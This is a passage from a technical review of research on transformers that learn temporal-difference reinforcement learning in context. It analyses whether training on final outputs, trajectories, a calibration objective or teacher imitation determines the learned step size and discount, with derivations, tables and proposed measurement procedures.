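Later work removes some of these conditions. In their chain-of-thought paper, Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for sampled transitions and general features, with one layer applied repeatedly. Their loss measures the average TD update on the transitions in the prompt, and it goes to zero with high probability as the number of passes grows, provided the trajectories are long enough. However, all the training trajectories come from a single process, so the result doesn't explain the role of varied tasks. For softmax attention,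 Xie and colleagues bound the norm of the expected update at finite depth and context length. One term in their bound grows exponentially with depth but is only inversely proportional to context length, so the context length must grow much faster than the depth to keep that term small.

### Does the proof require a step size of 1?

The TD weights in the theorem have $C_l = I$. To test whether this matters, multiply both active blocks of $Q$ by a number $a$. The corner of $P$ stays at 1, so the new weights still belong to the set that the theorem considers. Each layer now computes

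$$w_{l+1} = w_l + a\,(r + \gamma T w_l - w_l) = a r + M_a w_l, \qquad M_a = (1-a)I + a\gamma T$$

The errors become

$$v - w_L = M_a^L v, \qquad r + \gamma T w_L - w_L = M_a^L r$$

For $a$ between 0 and 1, multiplying by $M_a$ reduces the largest entry to at most $1 - a + a\gamma = 1 - a(1-\gamma)$ times its previous size, and this factor is less than 1 for every positive $a$. The gradient bound still holds because its recursion has the same form, with $M_a$ in place of $\gamma T$. The product of error and gradient therefore still goes to zero.

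This derivation is an inference from the published proof, but each step carries over directly. Every step size $a$ with $0 < a \le 1$ gives a global minimiser in the same sense as $a = 1$. The range even extends slightly further, to all $a$ below $2/(1+\gamma)$, or about 1.05 at $\gamma = 0.9$. (In the convention with the factor $1/n$, $a = 1$ corresponds to a step size of $n$.)

Xie and colleagues' theorem allows this freedom, since it holds for every fixed step size between zero and a limit that depends on the process. The limit is very conservative. For the matrix $A$ of the two-state chain, their formula gives about 0.007, although TD converges there for step sizes up to about 2.1. The theorem does not cover the chain itself, because the chain strictly alternates between its states. Every step size within the theorem's range leads to the same limiting loss of zero.

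The discount behaves differently, because if $k/c$ is not 1, a deep network converges to the values $v'$ for some other discount $\gamma'$, and the average TD error settles at $(\gamma - \gamma')\,T v'$ instead of zero. For the two-state chain with an effective discount of 0.45, this leaves errors of 0.56 and 0.25 at the two states, however many layers there are. In the deep limit, the average update changes both $k$ and $c$ in directions that move $\gamma'$ towards the discount in the training target. So training on predictions corrects a wrong discount under the theorem's other conditions. This suggests that the blocks in the trained networks are nearly equal because the prompt and the target use the same discount.

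The proof also does not single out TD. The complete prompt contains expected successors, which removes the residual gradient method's double-sampling bias. With a small enough step size, a deep residual-gradient network therefore also converges to the true values. Its weights belong to the theorem's set and are a global minimiser by the same reasoning, so the theorem cannot explain why training produced TD instead. TD's speed is a more plausible reason, since after 15 layers the residual gradient method had made far less progress than TD on the two-state chain.

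### Which minimiser does training reach?

Wang, Chandra and Zhang claim only that TD weights are one of the global minimisers of $J$. Training need not move towards a minimiser, because TD training follows the average update rather than reducing its size. For example, the all-zero network is an exact minimiser of $J$ when every entry is free to change, but in the first paper's experiments, training started from small random weights close to that network and moved away from it.

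The error at finite depth is therefore more informative about the step size than the limit is. For every process, the error has a component that is equal in all states, and each layer multiplies it by exactly $1 - a(1-\gamma)$. The table shows this component for 30 layers and $\gamma = 0.9$. The last column gives the component multiplied by the rate at which it falls as $a$ increases. In Monte Carlo training, the average update to $a$ from this component is proportional to that product.

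| $a$ | Factor per layer | Error left after 30 layers | Average update to $a$ (relative units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 74% | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 21% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 4% | 0.006 |

At small step sizes, training pushes $a$ up strongly. By $a = 1$, the average update is almost 280 times weaker than at $a = 0.1$, and random variation between tasks could easily outweigh it. The final step size of a deep network may therefore depend on the training learning rate, the number of tasks and the starting weights.

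A shallow network has a clearer optimum, but it isn't necessarily at 1. In this table's units, the best step sizes given earlier for the two-state chain are about 1.35 for three layers and 1.05 for 15 layers.

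## Can correct predictions reveal the step size and the discount?

The one-state task from the beginning, whose true value is 10 at a discount of 0.9, is enough to show how much a correct prediction can determine. Let a network run TD on this task with an effective step size $a$ and an effective discount $g$, which differs from 0.9 if the two blocks of $Q$ don't match. The TD error starts at 1. Each layer adds $a$ times the current error to the estimate and multiplies the error by $1 - a(1-g)$. After $L$ layers the estimate is

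$$w_L = \frac{1 - \left(1 - a(1-g)\right)^L}{1-g}$$

or simply $La$ if $g = 1$.

A one-layer network outputs $a$ whatever $g$ is, so a step size of 10 gives the right answer with every discount. With three layers, $a = 10$ and $g = 0.9$ give the right answer, but so do $a = 3.33$ and $g = 1$. The middle columns of the table show the step size that makes the prediction exactly 10 for each of three discounts. The last column shows which step sizes bring the prediction within 1% of 10 when the discount is correct.

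| Layers | $a$ if $g = 0.9$ | $a$ if $g = 0.95$ | $a$ if $g = 1$ | Within 1% at $g = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 to 10.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 4.13 | 3.33 | 7.8 to 12.2 |
| 15 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 2.6 to 17.4 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.7 to 19.3 |

A wrong discount can give the right answer because the network stops after $L$ layers. With $g = 0.95$ the estimates would eventually converge to 20, but a suitable step size brings them to 10 at the last layer. This step size has to be smaller in a deeper network. A correct prediction from a shallow network is therefore compatible with almost any discount. With a fixed positive step size and unlimited depth, the answer is right only if $g = 0.9$. Any step size strictly between 0 and 20 then works, so a correct prediction from a deep network is compatible with almost any step size in that range.

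Two correct predictions in a row would determine both the step size $a$ and the discount $g$ in this example. If the estimate is exactly 10 after three layers and again after four, the TD error after three layers must be zero. This requires $a(1-g) = 1$, so $a = 10$ and $g = 0.9$. *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses a similar training loss for tasks such as regression, comparing the outputs of the last several loops, rather than only the final output, with the correct answer. In a deep network, a second correct prediction adds little information, because almost every step size that brings the estimate within 1% of the correct value after 60 layers also does so after 61.

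### More states give more equations

For prompts that describe a task completely, each layer computes $w \leftarrow w + a(r + gTw - w)$, in the units of the previous section. Suppose that the reward vector $r$ is an eigenvector of the transition matrix $T$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, so that $Tr = \mu r$. The true values are then $r/(1-\gamma\mu)$, and the network's estimates are

$$w_L = \frac{1 - \left(1 - a(1 - g\mu)\right)^L}{1 - g\mu}\; r$$

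Other reward vectors are usually mixtures of eigenvectors, and the network must predict every component correctly. The one-state task has only the eigenvalue 1, and each further eigenvalue adds an equation for the same two unknowns, the step size and the discount.

Consider tasks in which the next state doesn't depend on the current one, for which $T$ has only the eigenvalues 1 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 requires $1 - (1-a)^L = 1$, so $a$ must be exactly 1 at every depth. The eigenvalue 1 then requires

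$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots + g^{L-1} = 10$$

The positive solution is 9 for two layers, about 2.54 for three, 0.939 for 15 and 0.9002 for 60. These tasks determine both numbers, but the discount they determine is wrong, and in a shallow network it is far too large. A three-layer network with $a = 1$ and $g = 2.54$ predicts perfectly on every task of this kind, whatever the rewards and however many states there are, but adding a fourth layer would make its predictions wrong. For example, if there are two equally likely states with rewards 0 and 1, the true values are 4.5 and 5.5, but with the fourth layer the estimates would be about 12.7 and 13.7.

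This fit fails for other transition probabilities. The factor in front of $r$ is a polynomial in $\mu$ of degree $L-1$, so it can equal $1/(1-\gamma\mu)$ for at most $L$ values of $\mu$. Once the training tasks contain more than $L$ different eigenvalues, no step size and discount are exactly right for all of them, and training on predictions can at best find a good compromise. Varied tasks therefore narrow the choice at finite depth, but the result depends on the depth and the mix of tasks, and its discount need not be 0.9.

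The two-state chain from the earlier sections, with eigenvalues 1 and −1, is an extreme case. With three layers and the correct discount, the best step size still leaves a sum of squared errors of about 23. With $a = 0.5$ and $g = 6.2$, the sum is only 2.9, with estimates of (3.10, 5.68) against true values of (4.74, 5.26). A ratio this far from 1 would be obvious even in a normalised plot, and the three-layer networks that Wang and colleagues trained have nothing like it. The many different eigenvalues in their random chains probably helped prevent such a ratio, but accurate predictions alone would not have ruled it out.

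This problem does not arise in linear regression, because the labels are fixed. A looped regression layer that converges has the right limit for any invertible preconditioner. The review *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theorem for this case, in which a trained looped layer performs $L$ gradient steps with a preconditioner close to the inverse covariance of the inputs. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (2024), models trained with two or five loops kept improving when the researchers ran them for many more, which is good evidence for a stable step size. For a TD network, the same test would also check the discount, because the extra loops would show whether the network converges to the wrong limit.

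### What the final output leaves open

Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026) give the general version of the one-state argument in *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, a paper mainly about how short a prompt can be. In one part, they study which training signal determines the weights of a TD layer. The prompt has one column per state, with one-hot features, the observed transition frequencies $\hat T$ (multiplied by $\gamma$) and the average observed rewards $\hat r$. All layers share the same weights. The value matrix $P$ is fixed at its TD form, with a 1 in the corner, which removes the rescaling ambiguity. Only two blocks of $Q$ can change, $-C^\top$ and $K^\top$ in the earlier notation. The target is $C = K = I$, which is TD with a step size of 1.

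Let $\delta_l$ be the vector of TD errors after $l$ layers, with one entry per state. It starts at $\hat r$ and changes by

$$\delta_{l+1} = F\delta_l, \qquad F = I - C + \gamma\hat T K$$

while the estimate is $w_l = C(\delta_0 + \delta_1 + \dots + \delta_{l-1})$.

Endpoint supervision compares only the converged estimate with the TD solution. Zhao and colleagues consider the blocks $-aI$ and $aI$ for $0 < a \le 1$, which give TD with a step size of $a$. All these networks have the same limit, so they all minimise the endpoint loss. Moving the two blocks from the target along the null direction $(-I, I)$ leaves the converged output unchanged, so training on converged outputs cannot determine the step size.

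The ambiguity is in fact much larger than one number. If $C$ is invertible and the layers converge, summing the series gives

$$w_\infty = \left(I - \gamma\hat T K C^{-1}\right)^{-1}\hat r$$

The two blocks, $K$ and $C$, affect the limit only through $KC^{-1}$, the matrix that scales the discount. Any invertible $C$ with $K = C$ gives the same limit as TD if the iteration converges. With 24 states, this leaves all 576 entries of the preconditioner $C$ free, and the step size is only their overall scale. The limit can therefore determine the discount if the tasks are varied enough, but it gives almost no information about the updates that lead to it.

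### Why the first two layers are enough

Trajectory supervision compares the estimate after every layer with the estimate of TD after the same number of updates. The first two estimates are

$$w_1 = C\hat r, \qquad w_2 = C\left(2\hat r - C\hat r + \gamma\hat T K\hat r\right)$$

If the reward vectors of different tasks point in enough directions, the first layer's output determines the block $C$ through the first equation. If $C$ is also invertible, the second layer's output gives $\gamma\hat T K\hat r$ for every task through the second equation. These values determine the block $K$ if the transitions and rewards vary enough across tasks.

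This is the idea behind Proposition 4.6 of Zhao and colleagues. It requires at least two layers and two conditions on the tasks:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat r\hat r^\top\right] \succ 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[(\hat r\hat r^\top)\otimes(\gamma^2\hat T^\top\hat T)\right] \succ 0$$

The symbol $\succ 0$ means positive definite, and $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which combines the two matrices into one that covers all pairs of reward and transition directions. Under the left condition, the rewards vary in every direction. Under the right one, every change to $K$ alters the second estimate on some of the tasks. When both conditions hold, any small change to the blocks near the target changes the sequence of estimates to first order, so the target is a strict local minimum of the trajectory loss.

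Zhao and colleagues state only this local result, but the two equations also imply that no other pair of blocks has zero loss. Zero loss requires $C\hat r = \hat r$ for all tasks, so $C = I$. It then requires $\hat T(K - I)\hat r = 0$ for all tasks, so $K = I$. There may still be poorer local minima in which training could get stuck.

Two studies of looped transformers outside reinforcement learning found a similar difference between the training signals. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), models had to follow links in a graph. When run for an extra loop, those trained on every step moved one link further, whereas those trained only on the final answer kept that answer. On a second task, which required four successive deletions of word pairs, a model trained only on the answer after the fourth loop already answered 255 of 256 requests correctly after the third. *Inside the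 Loop* (2026) also trained models without supervising intermediate steps. In most training runs, these models followed about one link per loop when they had enough loops and several per loop when they did not. The number of links followed per loop therefore depended on the depth, as the best TD step size does.

### Measuring both numbers in a trained network

The same reasoning gives a simple way to measure the step size and the discount of a trained linear-attention network. The final output is not enough, but the estimate after each layer is available too: it is the bottom-right entry of the matrix at that point, with its sign reversed. For a looped network with nearly scalar blocks, the procedure is:

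1. Build a prompt with one data column. Use a feature vector $\phi$ of length 1, put $\gamma\phi$ in the successor rows, and set the reward to 1. Use $\phi$ as the query as well.
2. Record the estimate $v_1$ after one layer. This is the effective step size $a$.
3. Record the estimate $v_2$ after two layers. The effective discount is

$$g = 1 - \frac{2 - v_2/v_1}{v_1}$$

4. Repeat with other unit vectors $\phi$. If the results vary, the network has different step sizes or discounts in different directions.

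For example, if $v_1 = 0.8$ and $v_2 = 1.565$, the step size is 0.8 and the discount is about 0.945. The formula for $w_L$ then gives an estimate of about 2.30 after the third layer. If the network's third estimate is clearly different, it isn't running TD with a fixed step size and discount.

The procedure uses only outputs, so neither the rescaling ambiguity nor any rescaling for plots affects it. It can also show whether a program divides by the number of columns. Replacing the single column with 30 identical copies leaves $v_1$ unchanged if the program averages over columns, and multiplies it by 30 if the program sums them.

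A further check is needed because a residual-gradient network also passes the third-layer test. On this prompt, it behaves exactly like TD with the correct discount and a smaller step size. Setting the successor rows to zero and measuring $v_1$ again distinguishes the two. In a TD network, $v_1$ should stay the same because the first layer does not use the next state. In a residual-gradient network at $\gamma = 0.9$, $v_1$ would become ten times larger.

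If the blocks are far from scalar, the procedure can recover them entry by entry. The data column has features $e_i$ (a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere) and a reward of 1. With $e_k$ as the query, the first estimate is entry $(k,i)$ of the effective preconditioner. To find $K$, the prompt has $e_k$ in the successor rows and $e_i$ as the query. The entry of $K$ in row $k$ and column $i$, including the factor from $P$, is then $v_2/v_1 - 2 + v_1$. With four features, this takes at most 32 short prompts.

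Someone who can see only the final output can measure the step size by using an undiscounted prompt. If the successor rows use a factor of 1 instead of 0.9, and the blocks in $Q$ match, the TD error of the single state never shrinks, so every layer adds exactly $a$ and the final output is $La$. A 30-layer network outputs 30 with a step size of 1 and 15 with a step size of 0.5, although the two predictions differ by only about 17% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and would differ by less than 0.02% at $\gamma = 0.5$. Ordinary training and testing never use the undiscounted prompt because its true value is infinite, so no finite prediction could be correct.

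Networks with separate weights in each layer need more prompts. The first estimate gives the first layer's step size, but the change from $v_1$ to $v_2$ depends on both the second layer's step size and the first layer's discount. Running the prompt once with zeros in the successor rows and once with $\gamma\phi$ separates the two, unless the first step size is 1.

### The calibration objective

Trajectory supervision determines the blocks in principle, but the estimate after many layers depends on $C$ and $K$ in a complicated way, so nothing guarantees that training will reach the target. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a simpler objective that uses one layer at a time. They replace the TD errors in the prompt with a random vector $u$ that has no preferred direction ($\mathbb{E}[uu^\top] = I$), reset the estimate to zero and run a single layer. The loss is

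$$\mathcal{J}(C,K) = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert Cu - u\rVert^2 + \lVert(I - C + \gamma\hat T K)u - \gamma\hat T u\rVert^2\right]$$

The left term compares the change in the estimate with $u$, the change that TD makes at a step size of 1. The right term compares the new TD errors with those that would remain after a TD update. Both targets can be computed from $u$ and the observed transitions, without first computing a value function.

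In the one-state task, with $C = a$ and $K = k$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{J} = \frac12\left[(a-1)^2 + \left(1 - a + \gamma(k-1)\right)^2\right]$$

which is zero only at $a = k = 1$. If the two blocks stay equal and only the step size varies, the right term is $(1-a)^2(1-\gamma)^2$, or 1% of the left term at $\gamma = 0.9$. Almost all the information about the step size therefore comes from the first change in the estimate, which the endpoint loss does not use.

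Theorem 4.8 shows that gradient descent on $\mathcal{J}$ reaches the target from any starting point. It assumes that the tasks' transitions cover every direction: all eigenvalues of $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2\hat T^\top\hat T]$ lie between two positive numbers $\sigma_-$ and $\sigma_+$. The loss is then a strongly convex quadratic, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point at $C = K = I$. With $\lambda_- = 0.382\min(1,\sigma_-)$, $\lambda_+ = 2.618\max(1,\sigma_+)$ and a training learning rate $\beta \le 1/\lambda_+$, the squared distance from the target after $t$ steps satisfies

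$$\lVert C_t - I\rVert^2 + \lVert K_t - I\rVert^2 \le (1-\beta\lambda_-)^{2t}\left(\lVert C_0 - I\rVert^2 + \lVert K_0 - I\rVert^2\right)$$

where the norms add up the squares of all entries. (The constants 0.382 and 2.618 are $(3 \mp \sqrt5)/2$.)

The condition on the transitions is necessary because, if $\hat T z = 0$ in every task for some vector $z$, adding multiples of $z$ to the columns of $K$ does not change the loss. Varied rewards are unnecessary because $u$ takes their place. For instance, it is enough that some share of the tasks have transitions that only permute the states, even if all tasks have the same rewards.

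The theorem depends on $P$ staying fixed. If training could also change the corner entry of $P$, the loss would no longer be quadratic, and the rescaling ambiguity would return.

### The recovery experiment

Zhao and colleagues compared the three training signals on 2,400 random tasks with 24 states each. The tasks came from six families: dense random transitions, sparse transitions, symmetric transitions, transitions between blocks of states, transitions that don't depend on the current state, and permutations. Every state had eight observed transitions, and the discount was 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. Networks trained on whole trajectories or on endpoints ran for 30 layers. The researchers again fixed $P$, which left 1,152 trainable numbers in the two blocks. Every signal used the same five random initialisations, all close to zero.

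Nobody can run an infinitely deep network, so the substitute for endpoint supervision compares the estimate after 30 layers with a target made from the rewards and the same network's discounted estimate for the next state. The target is treated as a constant. This method is close to multi-task TD, except that it averages over next states instead of sampling them.

The parameter error in the table is the distance from the target, scaled to be about 1 at the start. The last column shows the largest error in the estimates at any depth, relative to the length of the reward vector and averaged over 120 new tasks. Adam is a widely used variant of gradient descent.

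| Training signal | Steps | Parameter error | Average diagonal entries | Largest error at any depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, gradient descent | 3,000 | $1.0 \times 10^{-15}$ | −1 and 1 | $6.8 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| Trajectory, Adam | 6,000 | 0.074 | −0.992 and 0.992 | 0.076 |
| Endpoint after 30 layers, Adam | 6,000 | 0.51 | −0.81 and 0.82 | 0.63 |

With calibration, the error fell to the limit of numerical precision. This agrees with the theorem, which guarantees a reduction of at least 1.3% per step for these tasks and this learning rate. Adam did equally well on the same loss, so the optimiser does not explain the difference between calibration and the other two signals.

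Trajectory supervision was slower but still making progress, with the parameter error falling to 0.0033 in three runs of 20,000 steps. Zhao and colleagues attribute the slowness to a shallow valley in the loss along the family of step sizes, where the loss is 0.15 at $a = 0.5$ and only 0.005 at $a = 0.9$. The valley can't be the whole reason, because after 6,000 steps the step size was within 1% of the target and most of the remaining error was in the off-diagonal entries, whose typical size was 0.014.

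On new tasks, the endpoint network's estimate was within 0.04 of TD's after 30 layers, but it was off by 0.50 after one layer, 0.42 after two, 0.29 after five and 0.17 after ten. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the step size. The diagonals fit that explanation, since both are about 19% too small and their ratio is within about 2% of 1. But the off-diagonal entries, with a typical size of 0.1, contribute almost nine-tenths of the squared parameter error, as one would expect if endpoint training leaves the whole preconditioner unconstrained.

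The result also depends on where training stopped. After 30 layers, TD's estimates violate the endpoint condition by 0.004 on the new tasks, compared with 0.011 for the trained network. The exact TD weights would therefore have scored better than the weights Adam found. At this depth the loss is still lower for a step size near 1, but the difference is too small to bring the network there in 6,000 steps.

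### The same weights in a normalised plot

These results may seem to contradict the earlier finding that training on predictions alone produces TD weights. Wang, Chandra and Zhang also used 30 shared layers and trained only on final estimates, and they found the TD pattern in every setting. Zhao and colleagues used a similar training signal but concluded that it does not identify the update.

The two papers measure different things. Wang, Chandra and Zhang divided $Q$ by its largest entry before plotting it. Doing the same to the endpoint network's $Q$ makes the diagonals roughly −1 and 1 and the typical off-diagonal entry roughly 0.12. If the off-diagonal entries vary randomly from one network to the next, averaging over 20 networks would shrink them to about 0.03. The plot would then show the TD pattern with mild noise, which is how Wang, Chandra and Zhang describe their own results. The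 network with a parameter error of 0.51 could therefore pass their test, and their networks might fail Zhao and colleagues' test.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of target. Zhao and colleagues count any step size other than 1 as an error because their reference algorithm has a step size of 1. Networks trained on values have no such reference, so a step size of 0.81 is only a property of the trained network. The task does define a correct discount, however. On the discount, the endpoint experiment supports the earlier finding, because the two blocks ended up nearly equal, as they must for the effective discount to match the prompt's. This support is limited to 30 layers, and the examples above show that a shallower network can predict well with a discount that is far too high.

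Agreement across random seeds would not show that the loss determines the step size either. All five endpoint runs ended with a parameter error between 0.50 and 0.54, but they began with similarly small weights and followed the same training schedule, so they may have slowed down at about the same point. To test whether the loss determines the step size, one could start some networks with large weights and others with small ones, train them until the loss stops falling, and measure $v_1$ in each.

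## Does training on the update itself recover the numbers?

In imitation training, the prompt contains the current value weights $w$ as well as the transitions. The training target is $w$ after one update by a known rule, called the teacher. This target depends on the teacher's step size and discount, so imitation training is the most direct way to train a network on the two numbers.

A single layer is enough to recover both the step size and the discount. The earlier networks started from an estimate of zero, so the discount had no effect until the second layer. Here the starting estimate $w$ usually isn't zero. In the one-state task with a reward of 1, an update with step size $a$ and discount $g$ turns $w$ into $w + a(1 + gw - w)$. The target is $a$ when $w = 0$ and $1 + ag$ when $w = 1$, so these two targets determine both numbers. Zhao and colleagues' calibration objective uses the same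 principle, but Liang and Lai let training change both matrices and use ordinary updates as targets.

### Policy evaluation inside two control methods

SARSA and actor-critic, the two control methods that Liang and Lai study, each contain a policy evaluation update. Batch SARSA has the same formula as batch TD(0), except that $\phi_j$ holds the features of a state-action pair. If the policy is fixed, the next pair depends only on the current one, so the pairs form a Markov reward process and SARSA is TD(0) on these pairs. In control, the policy changes as $w$ changes, but each prompt contains only one $w$, so the network still has to perform one batch TD(0) update. In actor-critic, the critic estimates values with TD(0) on states.

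### The SARSA weights

The prompt keeps the familiar data columns and adds a last column for the current weights:

$$Z = \begin{bmatrix} x_0 & \cdots & x_{n-1} & 0 \\ 0 & \cdots & 0 & \tilde w \end{bmatrix}, \qquad x_j = \begin{bmatrix} \phi_j \\ \gamma\phi_{j+1} \\ R_{j+1} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \tilde w = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ w \end{bmatrix}$$

The network's output is the last $d$ entries of the last column. In the notation used so far, the parts of the score and value matrices that matter are

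$$Q_{\text{eff}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -I \\ 0 & I \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{eff}} = \begin{bmatrix} \alpha I & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The score $x_j^\top Q_{\text{eff}}\tilde w$ is the TD error of transition $j$, and $P_{\text{eff}}\,x_j$ is $\alpha\phi_j$. Their product, averaged over the transitions, is the SARSA update. With 36 features, the blocks $Q_{\text{eff}}$ and $P_{\text{eff}}$ hold 5,329 of the 24,200 entries in the two matrices. Most of the other entries cannot affect the output. The rest would add an unwanted cubic term in $w$, so Liang and Lai initialize them to zero and prove that they stay zero during training.

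To see which numbers the teacher determines, replace the 1 in $Q_{\text{eff}}$ by $b$, the two identity blocks by $-cI$ and $kI$, and $\alpha$ in $P_{\text{eff}}$ by $\eta$. The layer then adds

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(b R_{j+1} + k\gamma w^\top\phi_{j+1} - c\,w^\top\phi_j\right)\phi_j$$

to $w$. The effective step size is $\eta c$ and the effective discount is $\gamma k/c$, as before. This prompt format also allows a third error, because the layer multiplies every reward by $b/c$. The network reproduces the teacher only if $\eta b$, $\eta c$ and $\eta k$ all equal $\alpha$. The rescaling ambiguity remains.

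Three short prompts are enough to measure these products. Each has one data column, with a feature vector $\phi$ of length 1 for the current pair:

| Current weights | Reward | Successor rows | Output | With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 1 | $0$ | $\eta b\,\phi$ | $0.2\,\phi$ |
| $\phi$ | 0 | $0$ | $(1-\eta c)\,\phi$ | $0.8\,\phi$ |
| $\phi$ | 0 | $\gamma\phi$ | $(1-\eta c+\gamma\eta k)\,\phi$ | $0.9\,\phi$ |

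Actor-critic updates the critic and the policy with the same TD error. The value matrix multiplies this error by $\alpha_v\phi_j$ for the critic and by $\alpha_\pi\gamma^j g_j$ for the policy. The vector $g_j$ is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters makes the chosen action more likely. The prompt supplies $\gamma^j g_j$ already computed.

### How varied must the tasks be?

Liang and Lai prove that training converges to these weights if it starts close enough to them and the tasks are sufficiently varied. Apart from a requirement that all quantities stay bounded, they state four conditions:

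- The current weights $w$ must vary in every direction. If $w$ were zero in every prompt, the discount would again have no effect on the output.
- The features and the visited state-action pairs must vary. Some random exploration in the policy helps with this.
- The TD errors must remain informative. Near the solution of a task the average update vanishes, so many tasks with a few prompts each are better than a few tasks with many prompts.
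- Errors in the score matrix must not cancel errors in the value matrix. They cancel exactly under rescaling, which is harmless, but no other change to the weights may do the same.

Each condition corresponds to a number that can be estimated from sampled prompts. For their SARSA tasks, Liang and Lai obtained values for the three kinds of variation, which must all be positive, of 0.154, 0.043 and 0.0039. Their measure of cancellation was 0.885, where 1 would mean complete cancellation.

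Under these conditions, the loss falls exponentially and the weights converge to one member of the rescaling family. The proof covers gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. This result is stronger than the invariant-set result for value training, which doesn't show that training ever reaches the set. But the region where the theorem guarantees convergence is tiny. With the measured numbers and the experiment's feature ranges, the theorem's formula gives a radius below 0.00002, even for the most favourable scaling. The SARSA network's small random starting weights were typically more than 4 away from the nearest solution. The theorem therefore describes the end of training at best, and experiments are needed to find out whether training gets that far.

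The calibration objective, which fixes the value matrix, has the stronger guarantee of convergence from any starting point.

### Perfect cosines

Liang and Lai trained one-layer networks on 5,000 random tasks with nine states, four actions and a discount of 0.5. Each prompt contained 20 transitions. The SARSA teacher used a step size of 0.2, and the actor-critic teacher used 0.8 for the critic and 0.2 for the policy. The teacher's updated weights went into the next prompt, so the network's own errors did not accumulate during training.

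They compared the trained blocks with the theoretical ones by cosine similarity. They also ran each network in a closed loop on 100 new tasks, feeding its output back as the next $w$ and using it to choose actions. The table shows the results; the return is the discounted sum of rewards, averaged over tasks.

| Training tasks | SARSA cosines (score, value) | SARSA return | Actor-critic cosines (score, value) | Actor-critic return |
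|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.411, 0.856 | 0.30 | 0.571, 0.934 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.980, 0.964 | 0.37 | 0.973, 0.988 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.997, 0.993 | 0.40 | 0.993, 0.995 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.41 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.39 |
| Teacher | | 0.42 | | 0.39 |

Liang and Lai chose the cosine because it ignores a block's length, which is ambiguous under rescaling. But computing a separate cosine for each block also discards the product of the two lengths, which is the step size. If training had doubled $P_{\text{eff}}$ and left $Q_{\text{eff}}$ unchanged, both cosines would still be 1.000, but the step size would be 0.4.

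Ratios within a block affect the cosine only weakly. A value that rounds to 1.000 allows a mismatch of up to about 6% between the two identity blocks, so the SARSA network's effective discount could be from about 0.47 to 0.53. The reward entry is only one of 73 nonzero entries in the score block, so it could be off by a quarter. In actor-critic, the value block's cosine confirms the 4:1 ratio between the critic's and the policy's step sizes to within about 8%. Halving the policy's step size alone would lower this cosine only to 0.976. An error of this kind may explain why the actor-critic network earned less than half the teacher's return after 500 tasks, although its cosines were already above 0.97.

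Liang and Lai repeated the SARSA experiment with MountainCar, a control problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The state is the car's continuous position and velocity, and the features were 12 overlapping bell-shaped functions for each of three actions. Both cosines were about 0.90 after 5,000 tasks and reached 1.000 and 0.997 after 10,000. The features are all positive and overlap, so they lack the sign-flip symmetry that helps explain the scalar blocks in value training. Imitation training doesn't need that symmetry to produce a scalar block, because the teacher uses the same step size for every feature. The discount was 0.99, so a learned discount just over 1% too high would equal 1. The cosine would still be about 0.99999, so we cannot tell from the published figure whether the learned discount is below 1.

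### How large is the learned step size?

The best evidence in Liang and Lai's appendix is the training loss, because it compares the updates and not just their directions. If only the step size were wrong, by a fraction $\delta$, the loss would be $\delta^2/2$ times the average squared length of the teacher's update. Their estimate for the third condition puts a lower limit on that length, so a step size 10% off would leave a SARSA loss of at least about 0.00003. The training loss fell roughly exponentially towards zero, so the error in the step size must have shrunk with it.

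The returns are weaker evidence, because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate uses only the order of the estimates, and networks with rather different step sizes could produce the same order.

The same problem affects the most striking test, a cliff walk on a three-by-three grid. The agent must get from one corner to the opposite one without entering the centre cell, and one move in ten is replaced by a random one. Liang and Lai used the SARSA network trained on random nine-state tasks, without further training. After 100 updates in context, its policy took 4.56 steps on average, the same as the teacher's. The best possible average is 4.50, and random moves take about 53 steps. Both agents faced the same random events, so choosing the same actions was enough to make their averages identical.

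The cliff walk is more informative about the discount. The network was trained only with a discount of 0.5, but the test prompts used 1. If it had learned to apply a fixed discount of 0.5, its update would have differed from the teacher's. Its success fits the construction, in which the score matrix contributes a ratio of 1 and the prompt supplies the discount.

### Q-learning puts the discount in the weights

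In *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control*, a two-layer transformer learns to imitate a softened form of Q-learning. As described earlier, the prompt lists the next actions' features without $\gamma$, so the network has to store the discount itself. The first layer averages these features:

$$\bar\phi_j = \sum_a \pi_{j,a}\,\phi_{j,a}^{+}, \qquad \pi_{j,a} \propto \exp\left(w^\top\phi_{j,a}^{+}/\tau\right)$$

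Here $\phi_{j,a}^{+}$ holds the features of action $a$ in the next state. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the average favours the best action. The second layer then performs a batch TD update, using $\bar\phi_j$ in place of the next state's features.

Six blocks are sufficient for the whole computation, and the paper proves that removing any one of them makes the output wrong for some prompts. With the bias entries, which are all zero, left out, the solution is:

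| Block | Value |
|---|---|
| First-layer scores | $A = I/\tau$ |
| First-layer values | $L$ |
| Second-layer scores: current features | $K_- = -cI$ |
| Second-layer scores: averaged next features | $K_+ = c\gamma L^{-\top}$ |
| Second-layer scores: reward | $c$ |
| Second-layer values | $C = (\alpha/c)I$ |

Since $L$ can be any invertible matrix and $c$ any nonzero number, 1,297 numbers remain free with 36 features. The teacher determines only the combinations

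$$\tau A = I, \qquad L^\top K_+ = \gamma c I, \qquad cC = \alpha I$$

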